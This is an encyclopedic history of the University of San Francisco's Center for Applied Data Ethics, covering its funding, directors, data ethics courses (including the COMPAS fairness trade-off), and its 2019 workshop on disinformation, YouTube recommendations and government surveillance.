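# The Center for Applied Data Ethics at the University of San Francisco, 2019–2021

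## Founding, funding and leadership, from 2019 to today

The Center for Applied Data Ethics (CADE) is a small teaching and research center that the University of San Francisco, a private Jesuit university, opened in August 2019. Data ethics is the study of the harms and duties that arise when organizations collect data, analyze them and use them to make decisions about people, such as which patients get extra care or which neighborhoods the police patrol. The mathematician Rachel Thomas was the founding director. Craig Newmark, founder of the classified-advertising site craigslist, supported the center's first two years through his philanthropic organization. The university renamed it the Center for AI & Data Ethics (CAIDE) in 2023, and it was still active in November 2026.

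The Center is part of the university's Data Institute, which was founded in 2016 to bring together data science teaching and research. More than 900 entrepreneurs and employees of local technology companies had already taken the Institute's evening and weekend courses, according to Thomas (2019) in *USF Launches New Center of Applied Data Ethics*, and every student in the data science master's program spent eight months on a project with one of 160 partner companies. The Institute therefore gave the Center a downtown address and a ready audience, many of whom worked in the industry whose conduct the Center planned to examine.

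Thomas had been a researcher at the Data Institute since it opened. She earned her doctorate at Duke University in 2010, worked as a data scientist and was an early engineer at Uber. She then founded fast.ai with her husband, Jeremy Howard, to offer free courses in deep learning, the technique of training many-layered neural networks on data. In Scale Events' *fast.ai* (2021), a recorded conversation between the two founders, they recalled being bothered that the few people able to use this powerful technology had mostly studied with the same handful of advisers and were using their skills for advertising and photo sharing. They wanted people who knew about disaster relief or water supply to be able to use it too.

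When Thomas announced the Center, she addressed an obvious objection to running both organizations: if AI does the damage she described, why teach more people to build it? She replied that the danger lies in a homogeneous and exclusive group designing technology for everyone, and she named Amazon, Palantir and Facebook as prestigious employers with elite staff that were doing widespread harm. Her answer was about who should build these systems, while most of the Center's agenda concerned what companies and governments were already doing with them.

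### The harms and the method

Thomas's announcement of August 5, 2019 listed specific harms. One was unjust bias, as Amazon, IBM and others were selling police facial recognition that made far more errors on Black women. Another was surveillance, such as compiling millions of people's photographs into databases, often without their knowledge, for police forces, armies and foreign governments. She also named disinformation, meaning false or misleading material spread on purpose, and said that YouTube's automatic choice of the next video disproportionately promoted it. She objected that police departments were adopting predictive policing, software that forecasts where crime will occur or who will commit it, with little transparency or oversight. In her view, technology companies were not held accountable for any of these harms.

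Three months later she illustrated the list with cases from a single week's news. *Concerned about the impacts of data misuse?* (Thomas, 2019) described an algorithm that health systems had applied to over 200 million patients. It was more likely to recommend extra care for relatively healthy white patients than for sicker Black patients. The paper also covered a Russian influence operation in six African countries, run through 73 Facebook pages, many of which posed as local news outlets. The third case was a report by Sidewalk Labs, an urban development company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. The company had consulted Indigenous people and mentioned the consultation many times in the report's 1,500 pages, but included none of the 14 recommendations that came out of it. The cases have almost nothing in common technically, and the last barely involves algorithms. Thomas chose this range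 deliberately, because she treated data misuse as a problem of power and incentives in which software is only one of the tools.

Thomas argued that changing individual behavior would not correct bad incentives, so the country needed well-informed laws. She said it lacked people to write them, because few legislators understood the technology and few people in the industry understood policy. The Center would therefore work through education, research, public policy and civil advocacy. It would not write its own set of AI ethics principles, because many already existed and Thomas preferred to give a platform to people who were doing good work. For the first year, she planned public seminars, a technology policy workshop, an evening course, a required course for the master's students and year-long research fellowships.

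The Center held its first seminar on August 19, two weeks after the announcement, and had hosted three speakers by early November.

Thomas and David Uminsky, the Data Institute's executive director, described the center's purpose somewhat differently at its launch. In the university's own announcement on August 12 (University of San Francisco, 2019), Uminsky spoke of equipping individuals to do ethical data science and helping the industry address the causes of its ethical problems. Thomas spoke of systemic change and of bringing policymakers together with technology workers who do not represent corporate interests. The two aims are compatible, since an employee who has taken a data ethics course could plausibly advise a legislator, but they lead to different spending priorities. A part-time course for professionals serves Uminsky's aim directly, but it serves Thomas's only if the graduates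 go on to get involved in policy.

### Newmark's gifts and independence from the industry

The August 12 announcement also disclosed a $750,000 gift from Craig Newmark Philanthropies for the first year. On July 9, 2020, the University of San Francisco announced a second gift of $500,000 for another year in *Craig Newmark Philanthropies Renews Support for Center for Applied Data Ethics* (2020). The second gift was a third smaller, and neither the donor nor the university explained why. The two gifts total $1.25 million.

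The university reported that in its first year the Center completed long projects with Airbnb and with the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, and that three research fellows joined. The Center also awarded 23 full fellowships to its workshops and courses as part of its support for students and researchers from underrepresented groups. These fellowships evidently paid for attendees' places, while the research fellowships were full-time positions. Thomas (2020) wrote in *Introducing the first cohort of USF CADE Data Ethics Research Fellows* that she wished the Center could have offered more research fellowships and hoped to expand the program.

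Newmark may have made a third gift to the Center after 2020, but the evidence is thin. *Every Link Matters*, an article Kennedy wrote for the university's fundraising office in or after 2021, reports that Newmark's latest gift to the university was $600,000 and that he had given over $4.6 million in a decade. That total covers the Center, a group for women in technology and a center for public service, but the article does not divide it among them or say that any of the $600,000 went to data ethics. The two known gifts to the Center make up a little over a quarter of the ten-year total. The university's *Research, Projects & Publications* page also lists a "Craig Newmark Fund for Data Ethics, 2019", but does not give an amount or indicate whether the fund still pays for anything.

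Before it announced any donor, the Center said publicly that it would rely on donations from individuals and take none from corporations, according to BigDATAwire's *USF Launches Data Ethics Center* (2019), a trade-press report of August 7. The same report said that Thomas wanted legislation that corporate lobbyists had not written. Newmark's gift, five days later, was consistent with the policy, although it meant that the donations came chiefly from one person, who had made his name with an internet company.

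The policy was also limited to donations. In both of its funding announcements, the university listed the Data Institute's corporate partners (over 160 in 2019 and over 130 in 2020) among the resources the Center could draw on, but it set no terms in either for working with them. A center that completes a project with Airbnb has some reason to stay on good terms with the company. This worry applies to academic partnerships with companies in general, and nobody seems to have raised it about this Center in print. Thomas's conduct counts against it, since she attacked large technology companies by name in the post that launched the Center. She may have been freer to do so partly because Newmark's money did not come from the companies she was criticizing.

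### From Thomas to Alkhatib

By early 2021 the Center had become Thomas's main occupation. In February, Howard told AiLab that Thomas no longer spent most of her time on fast.ai, and that the ethics of the technology mattered enough for one of them to dedicate their life to it. He also discussed his coming return to Australia, his home country, which he called a "huge, greenfield opportunity" with smart people and great universities.

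The couple had moved by the time Scale Events posted their conversation on June 21, 2021. Howard said they had just arrived, and Thomas believed it was their first talk from Brisbane. The organizers still billed her as director of the Center, which makes a handover before the move less likely, though speaker biographies are often out of date. She may have run the Center from Australia for a while. Its seminars that spring were all online.

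Thomas later became a professor of practice at Queensland University of Technology's Centre for Data Science, according to *About*, on her own site, and *Professor Rachel Thomas*, a profile from the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research center. Neither gives a starting date, so it is unclear whether she moved to Brisbane for the job or took it after the move. On her site, she now describes herself as a master's student in microbiology and immunology. She lists the Center among her past positions and doesn't say why she left.

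Thomas's successor was Ali Alkhatib, a social computing researcher with degrees in anthropology and informatics. He had spoken in the Center's first seminar series in 2019 and joined it as a research fellow in 2020. *Ali Alkhatib*, an interview in the magazine Offscreen, introduced him as interim director. A University of San Francisco staff page listed him as director and Thomas as a past affiliate. Neither source is dated, but he was presumably interim director first. He was at least as critical of the industry as Thomas. He described himself to Offscreen as "an anthropologist shouting at engineers", and the editors called his interview the most explicit plea they had ever published for society to demand accountability from technology giants.

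Alkhatib's departure is even less well documented than Thomas's. Analytics India Magazine interviewed him as the Center's former director in *Is AI Disconnected from Reality?* The podcast Tech Won't Save Us introduced him in *Maybe We Should Destroy AI* as the Center's previous director, by then working with the magazine *Logic(s)*. Neither interviewer reported when or why he left.

The best evidence of when Alkhatib left is a list of former fellows that the University of San Francisco published in *Who We Are*. It gives 2021 for Razvan Amironesei and Nana Young, who were in the first cohort with him, and 2022 for Alkhatib. All three started in 2020, so the years are probably when they left the Center. But the list is not wholly reliable. It credits Alkhatib with a Stanford doctorate, whereas Thomas wrote in 2020 that he studied there "for a few years while pursuing a PhD", and the university's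 earlier staff page mentions only that he studied there.

### What ended in 2021

The newest entry on the Center's blog, the University of San Francisco's *Spring 2021 Data Ethics Seminar Series*, is a program of talks that ran until May 7, 2021. Anyone who followed only the blog could reasonably have concluded that the Center closed that year. The year that Newmark's second gift was meant to cover ended at about the same time as the talks, as did at least two of the first three research fellowships, and Thomas moved out of California.

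The Center stayed open after Thomas left, with Alkhatib as director. Its list of fellows includes two scholars under 2023, Christina Boyles of Michigan State University and Nantina Vgontzas of New York University, neither of whom was in the first cohort. The blog has no closing notice, and Thomas had written most of its earlier posts, so the lack of posts after she left is weak evidence that the Center closed.

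It is not clear that a lack of money caused the fellows and the director to leave in 2021. The fellowships were for one year from the outset, so the Center had planned for them to end then. The gifts were also for a year at a time, and somebody evidently kept the Center going after the second one expired, though the university has not said who. The pandemic is a weak explanation too, since the seminars continued online. Howard, Thomas's husband, told AiLab why he found Australia attractive, but his remarks do not explain why she gave up the directorship, and neither her own site nor the Center's pages give a reason.

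The documented facts are that a director moved abroad, funding and fellowships ran on one-year terms, and the pandemic moved public events online. Any of these could have made a change of director more likely, but no stated reason links them to the change.

### The new name and the Center in 2026

In 2023 the University of San Francisco added "AI" to the Center's name. The university said the change reflected how prominent artificial intelligence had become and matched what the Center was already doing. The change was modest, since Thomas's main examples in 2019 had included facial recognition and recommendation systems (software that chooses what a user sees next), both of which are AI by any usual definition.

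Under its new name, the Center has a new director, Robert Clements. He has a doctorate in statistics from the University of California, Los Angeles, and came to the university in 2022 from Optum, a health technology company, where he oversaw about 20 data scientists and managers. Before that he worked at Walmart Labs, UnitedHealthcare, GE Digital and Verisk Analytics. The university does not say when he took charge of the Center, but it cannot have been before 2022. That fits the date the list of fellows suggests for Alkhatib's departure, though there may have been a gap between their tenures.

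In November 2026 the University of San Francisco's *Who We Are* page still listed Clements as director and as an assistant professor in the master's program. It also listed six affiliated faculty and staff members, from fields including law, theology and neuroscience. Five further affiliates were researchers or practitioners, some with jobs at companies such as Intuit and Amgen, and at least two of the five had studied at the university. The page listed no research fellows, and it no longer included Thomas, whom the university had earlier kept on as an affiliate. In 2020 the Center had put much of its effort into full-time fellows from outside, but its successor appears to depend more on people who already teach at the university or have studied there.

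The Center's work has changed with its staff. In its front-page statement, the University of San Francisco's *Center for AI & Data Ethics (CAIDE)*, the Center lists some research themes that overlap with those of 2019 (bias, privacy and misinformation) and others that Thomas did not list, such as explainable AI, which tries to make a system's outputs understandable to people, and the use of AI for social good. The statement includes regulation as a subject of study, but not civil advocacy, one of the four means Thomas announced, or the accountability of technology companies as a cause in its own right. Clements describes the work as curriculum development, research and student projects that foster ethical leadership, which is close to Uminsky's description in 2019.

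The Center's teaching has lasted better than its other work. In 2026 the University of San Francisco was offering a certificate course in AI and data ethics in which participants analyze a real risk-assessment algorithm from the criminal justice system. Students in the master's program still do projects with outside organizations, including the American Civil Liberties Union of Northern California, and the Center's researchers have been building a collection of real-world case studies for classes.

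## The data ethics courses

In 2020 Thomas offered one data ethics syllabus in three forms. Working professionals took it as an evening certificate course at the Data Institute, on Mondays from January 27 to March 9. On March 19 she began teaching it online to the university's master's students in data science as a required course, MSDS 633. On August 19 she released it free online, with videos, a reading list and a few optional coding exercises.

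The evening students described themselves in a forum thread, *Introduce yourself here!* They included machine learning engineers at Adobe and LinkedIn, a data scientist at Salesforce, the director of product for San Francisco's digital services team, a hospital report developer, a former paralegal and several graduate students. Razvan Amironesei, who became one of the Center's first research fellows later that year, audited the class from San Diego. Many of the students already had doubts about their industry. The LinkedIn engineer wondered why Facebook was in the news so much more often than Pinterest, and suspected that Pinterest had just been lucky so far. Thomas did not have to persuade these students that the subject mattered. The master's students were a harder audience because they had to attend.

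Those students met on Thursday mornings. According to Thomas, in *Ethics in Data Science MSDS course*, they had a short weekly assignment, usually reflective questions on the reading, and a final exam on May 12. They could also write a blog post, and she offered to comment on drafts. She set four learning outcomes, which she kept for the free version:

- understand the effects of data misuse and what contributes to them, and identify different types of bias;
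- investigate how data and algorithms "shape, constrain, and manipulate" people's commercial, civic and personal experiences;
- analyze new products and situations for risks, and find ways to reduce them;
- have a set of ethical practices to use at work.

### Cases before theory

The course doesn't cover ethical philosophy properly until the third of its six lessons. Thomas explained in *Applied Data Ethics, a new free course* (Thomas, 2020) that starting with two active problems, disinformation and bias, would give students context and motivation before they turned to the foundations. In *Data Ethics* (Thomas, 2020), a book chapter he wrote with Thomas, Howard told readers more bluntly "don't expect too much from the theory." He had specialized in the philosophy of ethics at university and came away believing that nobody really agrees on what right and wrong are.

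Thomas did not go that far. In a recorded lecture, *Ethics for Data Science*, she said that disagreement over particular cases does not mean that anything goes. Her order of teaching still has a drawback, because students reach the principles only after the cases. A case can show them what harm looks like, but they need a principle to choose between two remedies that conflict, as they do in the fairness lesson.

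She also had to justify how much she left out, and for that she relied on *What Do We Teach When We Teach Tech Ethics?*, in which Fiesler, Garrett and Beard (2020) analyzed over 100 technology ethics syllabi. They found that topics varied enormously, from law and privacy to robots, cybersecurity and environmental impact, and that teachers came from many disciplines. They wrote that this variety "is not a bad thing," given the lack of standards in the field. They found more agreement on skills. Courses most often aimed to teach critique, followed by spotting issues and making arguments.

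Thomas concluded that no eight-week course could be comprehensive, and she chose topics that were urgent and practical. The study by Fiesler and colleagues supports leaving topics out, but it isn't evidence for her particular selection, because it examined syllabi rather than what students learned. Her criteria also favored harms that were already in the news. Environmental impact and labor were both on the study's list of topics, but neither got a lesson.

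### Disinformation, then fairness

Lesson 1 covers why false material spreads and how to recognize it. Thomas considered the problem typical of data ethics because it involves platform design, bad actors, human psychology and financial incentives. In *Lesson 1*, her annotated reading list, she recommended an article by Will Oremus on quick ways to check a claim. Professional fact-checkers use similar methods, which contradict the research techniques many people learned at school. She also assigned Rachelle Hampton's history of a 2014 campaign of fraudulent accounts, whose techniques later became common. The list includes Renee DiResta on propaganda and Guillaume Chaslot on recommendation systems, and Thomas pointed students to Rebecca Lewis for a view opposed to Chaslot's.

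Lesson 2 covers how to tell whether a system is fair and where unfairness comes from. Its central case is COMPAS, a score that some US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups, which is compatible with ProPublica's finding.

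For example, suppose a score sorts two groups of 1,000 defendants into high and low risk, and the police later rearrest half of group A and a fifth of group B.

| Invented example | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Later rearrested | 500 | 200 |
| Rated high risk | 500 | 200 |
| Rated high risk and rearrested | 400 | 160 |
| Rated high risk but not rearrested | 100 | 40 |
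| Precision (share of high-risk ratings that were right) | 80% | 80% |
| Recall (share of those rearrested whom the score had rated high risk) | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate (share of those not rearrested whom the score had rated high risk) | 100 of 500 = 20% | 40 of 800 = 5% |

By precision and recall, the score is equally good for both groups. Yet a person in group A who stays out of trouble is four times as likely to get a high-risk rating as such a person in group B. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gave the general rule, which in the terms of the table is:

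false positive rate = [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × recall

The base rate is the share of a group that is rearrested. With precision and recall both at 80%, the last two factors multiply to 0.2 for both groups. The first factor is 1 for group A and 0.25 for group B, so the false positive rates are 20% and 5%. When base rates differ, a score that produces any false positives cannot have the same precision, recall and false positive rate for both groups. A designer can equalize the false positive rates by moving the threshold for one group, but then precision or recall will differ.

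In the COMPAS data that Chouldechova used, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With these base rates, if precision and recall were equal for both groups, the equation would give a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The gap ProPublica found was somewhat larger, because COMPAS also had higher recall for Black defendants.

Thomas sent an earlier version of Chouldechova's paper to the master's students after questions in class. In the *Week 2* discussion thread, she warned them that the incompatibility between definitions of fairness did not make them all equally appropriate. The equation does not determine which error matters more, and a defendant wrongly held in jail would probably disagree with the company selling the score about that.

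### Where the numbers come from

The table relies on rearrest figures, which another required reading, Suresh and Guttag's *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (2019), gave students reasons to doubt. One of its examples is the use of "arrested" as a stand-in for "committed a crime." Suppose that 500 people in each invented group reoffended, and that the police caught all of them in group A but only 200 in group B. The score's precision and recall, calculated from rearrests, would still be identical for both groups, but the score would have missed 100 reoffenders in group A and at least 300 in group B. Adjusting the thresholds would not reveal this, because the error is in the records.

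Suresh and Guttag called this measurement bias, one of six sources of harm they distinguished:

- Historical bias: the data are accurate, but they describe a world that the designer should not want to reproduce.
- Representation bias: the data include too few examples of some group.
- Measurement bias: the recorded quantity is a poor proxy for the one that matters.
- Aggregation bias: one model covers groups that need different ones.
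- Evaluation bias: the test data or the measure of success do not suit the people on whom the system will be used.
- Deployment bias: people use or interpret the results in inappropriate ways, as when a judge misreads a risk score.

The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. In the paper's opening scenario, an engineer improves a smile detector that works badly on women by collecting more pictures of women. A colleague tries the same remedy on software that rates job candidates, but it doesn't help because the software learned from biased human ratings, and collecting more of them only repeats the bias.

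A team can also go wrong before it has any model to test. Passi and Barocas (2019) spent six months with a corporate data science team and argued in *Problem Formulation and Fairness* that fairness often depends on how a team defines its problem. One student's notes on the lesson, *Is it really fair or did you automate it?*, describe the case. The company sold car dealers the names of people with poor credit who wanted loans, and hoped to supply better leads. The dealers would not share their financing data, so the team settled for predicting whether a person's credit score was above or below 500. The project then failed because good data cost too much. In class, someone suggested asking buyers what down payment and monthly installment they could afford, which would have made the credit score unnecessary.

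Thomas spent more time on bias with the master's students, covering it in three recorded sessions. She had also given the evening class a satirical paper by Os Keyes about an algorithm for turning elderly people into slurry. The proposed system is fair, accountable and transparent, but plainly monstrous. Students who have spent an evening comparing error rates could easily forget to ask whether anyone should build a system at all.

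### From ethical theory to algorithmic colonialism

Lesson 3 covers how to reason about right and wrong and how to apply that reasoning at work. The *Syllabus* pairs Langdon Winner's *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* with a practical toolkit for engineers and designers by Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology. An optional paper by Eric Baumer and Six Silberman is about when designers should decline to build something.

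Lesson 4 covers who collects data about people and who is harmed by it. Students read a *New York Times* investigation of phone apps that track and share their users' locations, and Alvaro Bedoya's argument for treating privacy as a civil right. Thomas stressed that governments and others have used surveillance to suppress dissent and that it further harms people who are already marginalized. The topic is closely related to fairness because some people are surveilled more than others.

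In lesson 5 Thomas moved from individual scandals to the conditions that produce them, including venture capitalists' demand for very fast growth and the industry's reliance on metrics as stand-ins for goals that are hard to measure. The required readings include Tim O'Reilly's critique of Silicon Valley's favorite growth strategy, Thomas's article on metrics, and an essay by Alkhatib. Of all the lessons, this one covers the problems furthest beyond what an individual engineer can fix, and it comes closest to the systemic change that Thomas had announced as the Center's purpose.

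The last lesson was about algorithmic colonialism, the course's term for companies deploying technology in other countries and extracting data and profit, often with little awareness of local culture. Students read Abeba Birhane's *The Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* and a report by Amy Maxmen on whether tracking people through phone-call data can improve lives. Maxmen's subject complicates the argument because data that exposes people might also help them. Thomas closed with ways for students to stay involved and apply what they had learned at work.

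### Reach and effect

The course probably reached the most people as a book chapter. *Deep Learning for Coders with fastai and PyTorch* (Howard and Gugger, 2020), a 621-page programming manual, covers data ethics in its third chapter, so readers learning to build models encounter the subject early. The chapter follows part of Thomas's syllabus but makes a more personal appeal. It reminds programmers that the first person jailed in the Volkswagen emissions scandal was an engineer who had followed instructions. It also gives an example of a problem they can fix. Aurélien Géron, who once led YouTube's video classification team, described software that used a channel's topic to classify its videos and the videos' topics to classify the channel, so one mistake could spread. His remedy was to classify the channel using only video labels produced without information about the channel.

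Other teachers used the material. USC Libraries' *Fast.AI Practical Data Ethics* and Emory University's guide *Practical Data Ethics* both list the free course. The reading list for *People vs. Algorithms*, a data ethics class with its own Python bootcamp, includes a 2020 text by Thomas. In August 2021 fast.ai released *11 Short Videos About AI Ethics*, with a link to the full course. The library listings don't show whether anyone finished the course, and neither the university nor fast.ai seems to have published enrollment or completion figures, or any evaluation of what students did afterwards.

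Research on similar courses only partly fills the gap. *Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index* (Padiyath, Fiesler and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 464 computing students and professionals in the United States. Those who had taken a computing ethics or professionalism course were more confident that they could act on ethical concerns (a standardized coefficient of 0.30) and that workplaces would respond to those concerns (0.27). They were also somewhat more likely to believe that technology can solve any problem (0.17). The survey collected self-reports at a single point in time, so confident people may have been more likely to take such courses in the first place. Confident respondents more often reported having acted on an ethical problem at work, but the study did not test whether people who had taken a course did so more often.

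Their measure may also be a poor fit for Thomas's course. A student who finished lesson 5 doubting that employers listen to ethical complaints would score lower on workplace responsiveness, even if the lesson had left them better informed.

More recent research has not settled whether courses like these change what people do at work. *A Human-Centered Approach to Ethical AI Education in Underresourced Secondary Schools* (2026) relied mainly on end-of-course surveys, with no earlier measurements for comparison, and its authors cautioned that such answers do not directly measure learning or changes in behavior.

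### The 2027 certificate

The university still requires master's students to take Ethics in Data Science, according to its *Educational Programs* page, and it has rebuilt the evening certificate. The next session, led by Shubham Atreja, an assistant professor of data science and AI, runs on five Tuesdays from February 16 to March 16, 2027. It costs $1,195, or $395 for current students. An earlier version, held online, expected participants to have worked with data science tools, but the university now asks for no coding experience and also invites lawyers, compliance staff and people who buy AI products.

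Atreja's course moves theory back to the start, with ethical frameworks in the first session. The criminal-justice algorithm comes next, and participants debate what "fair" should mean, much as Thomas's students did. In the later sessions, which differ from Thomas's, participants try to break a generative AI model, sit on a mock ethics review board that decides whether a product should ship, and invent bleak futures in the style of the television series *Black Mirror*. Disinformation, the economics of Silicon Valley and algorithmic colonialism no longer have their own sessions.

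The new certificate is more practical about decisions inside an organization, and it gives people practice that a reading list cannot. One of its stated aims is to help participants make the case for responsible AI to their leadership. That assumes leaders are open to persuasion, and Thomas had spent lesson 5 on the incentives that might make them unwilling to listen.

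## Public events on disinformation and surveillance

The Center held a Tech Policy Workshop at the university on November 16 and 17, 2019. Thomas wanted it to start the collaboration between technologists and policymakers that she had called for at the Center's launch, and to show technologists why some ethical problems need a policy response.

Thomas (2020) reported in *Tech Ethics Crisis* that attendees included employees of several technology companies and of local government, activists, graduate students and nonprofit workers. Some traveled from Texas, Michigan and France. She released ten recordings between February 9 and March 31, 2020, starting with the two broadest talks. Y-Vonne Hutchinson, a former human rights lawyer, spoke about how social media helps people mobilize for violence, including white supremacist mass shootings. Catherine Bracy, who ran the nonprofit TechEquity Collaborative,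 argued that technology workers would make better ethical decisions if they knew more about the world outside their companies, beginning with their own neighborhoods.

### Disinformation and YouTube's feedback loop

Renée DiResta, the technical research manager at the Stanford Internet Observatory, had led one of two teams that studied Russian influence operations for the US Senate's intelligence committee. In her talk, which Thomas (2020) summarized in *Disinformation*, she argued that disinformation is a problem of the whole information ecosystem, so changing one software feature won't solve it. For example, the Russian operation in Africa that Thomas had written about shortly before the workshop also used WhatsApp and Telegram, so it could have continued even if Facebook had deleted every page.

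DiResta surveyed proposed laws on advertising, antitrust and privacy, and considered how each would affect the balance between privacy, security and free expression. Advertising rules can reveal who paid for a message, but they don't address false posts that people share for free. Requiring users to prove their identity might expose foreign operators, but it would also take anonymity away from everyone else. She wanted policymakers to adapt quickly, which is difficult when legislation takes years.

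Guillaume Chaslot worked on YouTube's recommendation system in 2010 and 2011. In *The Toxic Potential of YouTube's Feedback Loop*, an essay for WIRED, he recalled that one of his main tasks was to increase the time people spent on the site. By the time he wrote the essay, users were spending 700 million hours a day on videos that the system had recommended.

His workshop talk had the same title, and the fullest written account of it is the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Research summary* (2020). YouTube's engineers were trying to maximize watch time, and Chaslot noticed that the recommendations that raised it often led to divisive or extreme videos. When he told his team, they had little incentive to act because they feared that watch time would fall. The software kept recommending whatever held people's attention, and creators who saw such videos succeed made more of them, which gave the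 software more to recommend. Chaslot thought that people who believe the earth is flat or vaccines are dangerous did well because they formed active communities and put a lot of effort into their videos.

Propagandists can exploit this loop by trying many videos at little cost and building on whichever ones the software picks up. Removal usually comes too late, because a video can spread much faster than users can flag it and the company can take it down. Some uploaders also turned off comments, which had been one way to spot a suspicious video. Chaslot considered the delays worse in languages other than English, because companies invest less in them. In France, people raised concerns in 2006 and 2017 that YouTube was promoting pedophilia. The company did not act until 2019, after *The New York Times* covered the problem and major American companies pulled their advertising.

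Chaslot wanted YouTube to merge the system that maximizes engagement with the one that enforces its policies, so that engagement and policy would both be considered before a video was promoted. He also wanted it to use more informative signals than views and likes, such as the reasons people give when they report a video. But asking viewers for reasons interrupts their viewing, and YouTube makes its money from viewing. The incentive that caused the problem therefore also discourages his remedy, and YouTube would probably need outside pressure to adopt it.

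### Lewis's objection and the later audits

The master's syllabus cites Rebecca Lewis for an opposing view. *Alternative Influence*, her 2018 report for the research institute Data & Society, describes a network of scholars, pundits and internet celebrities who used YouTube to promote and profit from politics ranging from mainstream libertarianism to open white nationalism. Her explanation gives more weight to the influencers and their audiences. If she is right, the influencers would keep many of their viewers even after YouTube fixed its recommendations.

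Later research gives each of them some support. According to the review in *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026), one large audit showed that users could reach extremist videos by following recommendations, whereas Ledwich and Zaitsev (2019) found that YouTube's recommendations tended to favor mainstream media. Studies of what people watch are closer to Lewis's view. Most viewers of extreme videos reached them directly, through subscriptions or through links on other sites. The findings differ partly because an auditor's automated browser plays whatever is recommended, while people rarely watch extreme videos that don't match their existing interests.

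*From institutional journalism to political extremes* (Figeac, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent audit, but its data come from the French presidential campaign of early 2022. The researchers set up automated browsers with no viewing history. Each browser opened YouTube's French national news section, played a random video for about five minutes and then let autoplay choose four more. In more than 12,000 sessions, the browsers played about 59,000 videos and collected 1.31 million recommendations. The researchers hand-labeled the 1,000 most recommended sources, which covered 89.6% of the recommendations.

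| Source of recommended videos | First step | Fifth step | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Television channels | 96,000 | 74,000 | −23% |
| Radio stations | 63,000 | 50,000 | −21% |
| Online news sites | 27,000 | 18,000 | −33% |
| Print press | 24,000 | 8,000 | −67% |
| YouTube creators, including politicians | 51,000 | 65,000 | +27% |

The creators' share of these recommendations rose from about 20% to 30% over five videos, the direction Chaslot would expect. But the established outlets still had more than twice as many recommendations as the creators at the fifth step. Figeac and colleagues' conclusion that the system disproportionately privileges creators over journalism seems stronger than these figures justify.

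Their political result is more striking, but the numbers are inconsistent. They count 444,116 recommendations of far-left politicians' videos and 150,927 of far-right ones, but only 1,415 for the center, moderate left and moderate right combined. They define the politicians as a subset of the YouTube creators, yet their statistical models include only about 303,000 recommendations of creators' videos in total. The same models contain about 88,000 far-left and 15,000 far-right recommendations, and almost none for moderates.

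Parts of the audit still support Chaslot's critics. The far left and far right were already dominant at the first step, before the software had any history to use, and autoplay sustained their lead without increasing it much, which is poor evidence for a gradual slide toward extremes. The researchers also did not measure how much each camp had uploaded, so a party might have gained some of its prominence by posting constantly. In addition, a video from a far-left or far-right politician is not necessarily disinformation.

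For *Empire Amplifier* (2026), other researchers tested YouTube with the language set to Kyrgyz, which Chaslot might have expected it to neglect. They ran automated browsers on machines in Kyrgyzstan and recorded what YouTube offered on the homepage, in search results, in the sidebar and through autoplay. They say YouTube prioritized "colonial" content, presumably meaning Russian.

### Four principles for government technology

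The workshop's other main subject was surveillance, and Thomas (2020) drew practical advice from it in *4 Principles for Responsible Government Use of Technology*. Her first principle was to listen to local communities. In 2013 Oakland planned a surveillance center with facial recognition, license-plate readers, and more than 700 cameras in schools and public housing. Brian Hofer, a resident who had never been to City Hall, began attending council meetings with other opponents. They learned that city staff had discussed using the center to watch protests. The city dramatically scaled back the plans and set up a privacy commission, which was still advising it on purchases when Thomas wrote.

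Detroit's council approved police use of facial recognition despite protests. Tawana Petty, a poet and organizer born in the city, pointed out that Detroit is 79% Black, while San Francisco and Oakland, which both banned the technology, are 5% and 25% Black. Three cities are too few to separate the effect of race from that of wealth or local politics, but her comparison is a reason to ask whose objections councils take seriously.

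Thomas's second principle was to beware of nondisclosure agreements. New York City appointed a task force in 2017 to examine the city's automated systems, then refused to give members even a basic list of them because the information was proprietary. Elizabeth Joh, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, described a more serious example at the workshop. Police departments that bought cell-site simulators, which locate a person's phone, had to agree to drop a prosecution rather than reveal that they had used one. The law on police searches develops largely through court cases, and judges cannot develop it for devices they don't know the police are using.

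The third principle, that security is not the same as safety, came from Petty. Under Detroit's Project Green Light, more than 500 businesses had installed cameras that stream live video to the police, who gave participants priority over other businesses. Petty said the program made her feel less safe. Her alternative was to give residents chairs and encourage them to sit on their front porches. Young people in Milwaukee had tried this in 1980 so that neighbors could watch over children walking to school. Rumman Chowdhury, who led responsible AI work at the consulting firm Accenture, added that surveillance often brings militarization, and that heavily militarized societies tend to have low trust. She argued that the idea of the "smart city" had come to serve surveillance, and proposed that communities help design the technology around them.

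Finally, Thomas said that governments should not let companies make policy decisions through product design. Body camera manufacturers, for example, often decide whether an officer can switch off the camera and who may see the video, though these are questions of public accountability. One manufacturer, Axon, had relationships with 17,000 of the country's 18,000 police departments.

Kristian Lum, the lead statistician at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, showed that a single analyst can make policy too, by describing a government agency's model whose builder had hand-picked coefficients from several versions of a dataset (Shin, 2020, *Reflection on USF tech policy and data ethics workshop*). An audit uncovered the manipulation only much later. Lum also criticized predictive policing and examined how police discretion affects the risk scores that courts use before trial. Both kinds of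 software rely on police records, which have the measurement bias that Thomas's students read about. Forecasts based on these records can also send officers back to the same streets, where they will record more crime.

### San Francisco's facial recognition ban

Hofer later helped draft San Francisco's ban. At the workshop he joined a panel with Lee Hepner, a legislative aide who had also worked on the ban, Linda Gerull, the city's chief information officer, and Heather Patterson, an Intel researcher who sat on Oakland's privacy commission. *6 Important Videos about Tech, Ethics, Policy, and Government* (Thomas, 2020) lists the obstacles they discussed, including the gap between how a city intends to use a technology and how it actually uses it. Patterson said companies often neglect what cities need. A city may want a product that collects less data, but few companies set out to build one.

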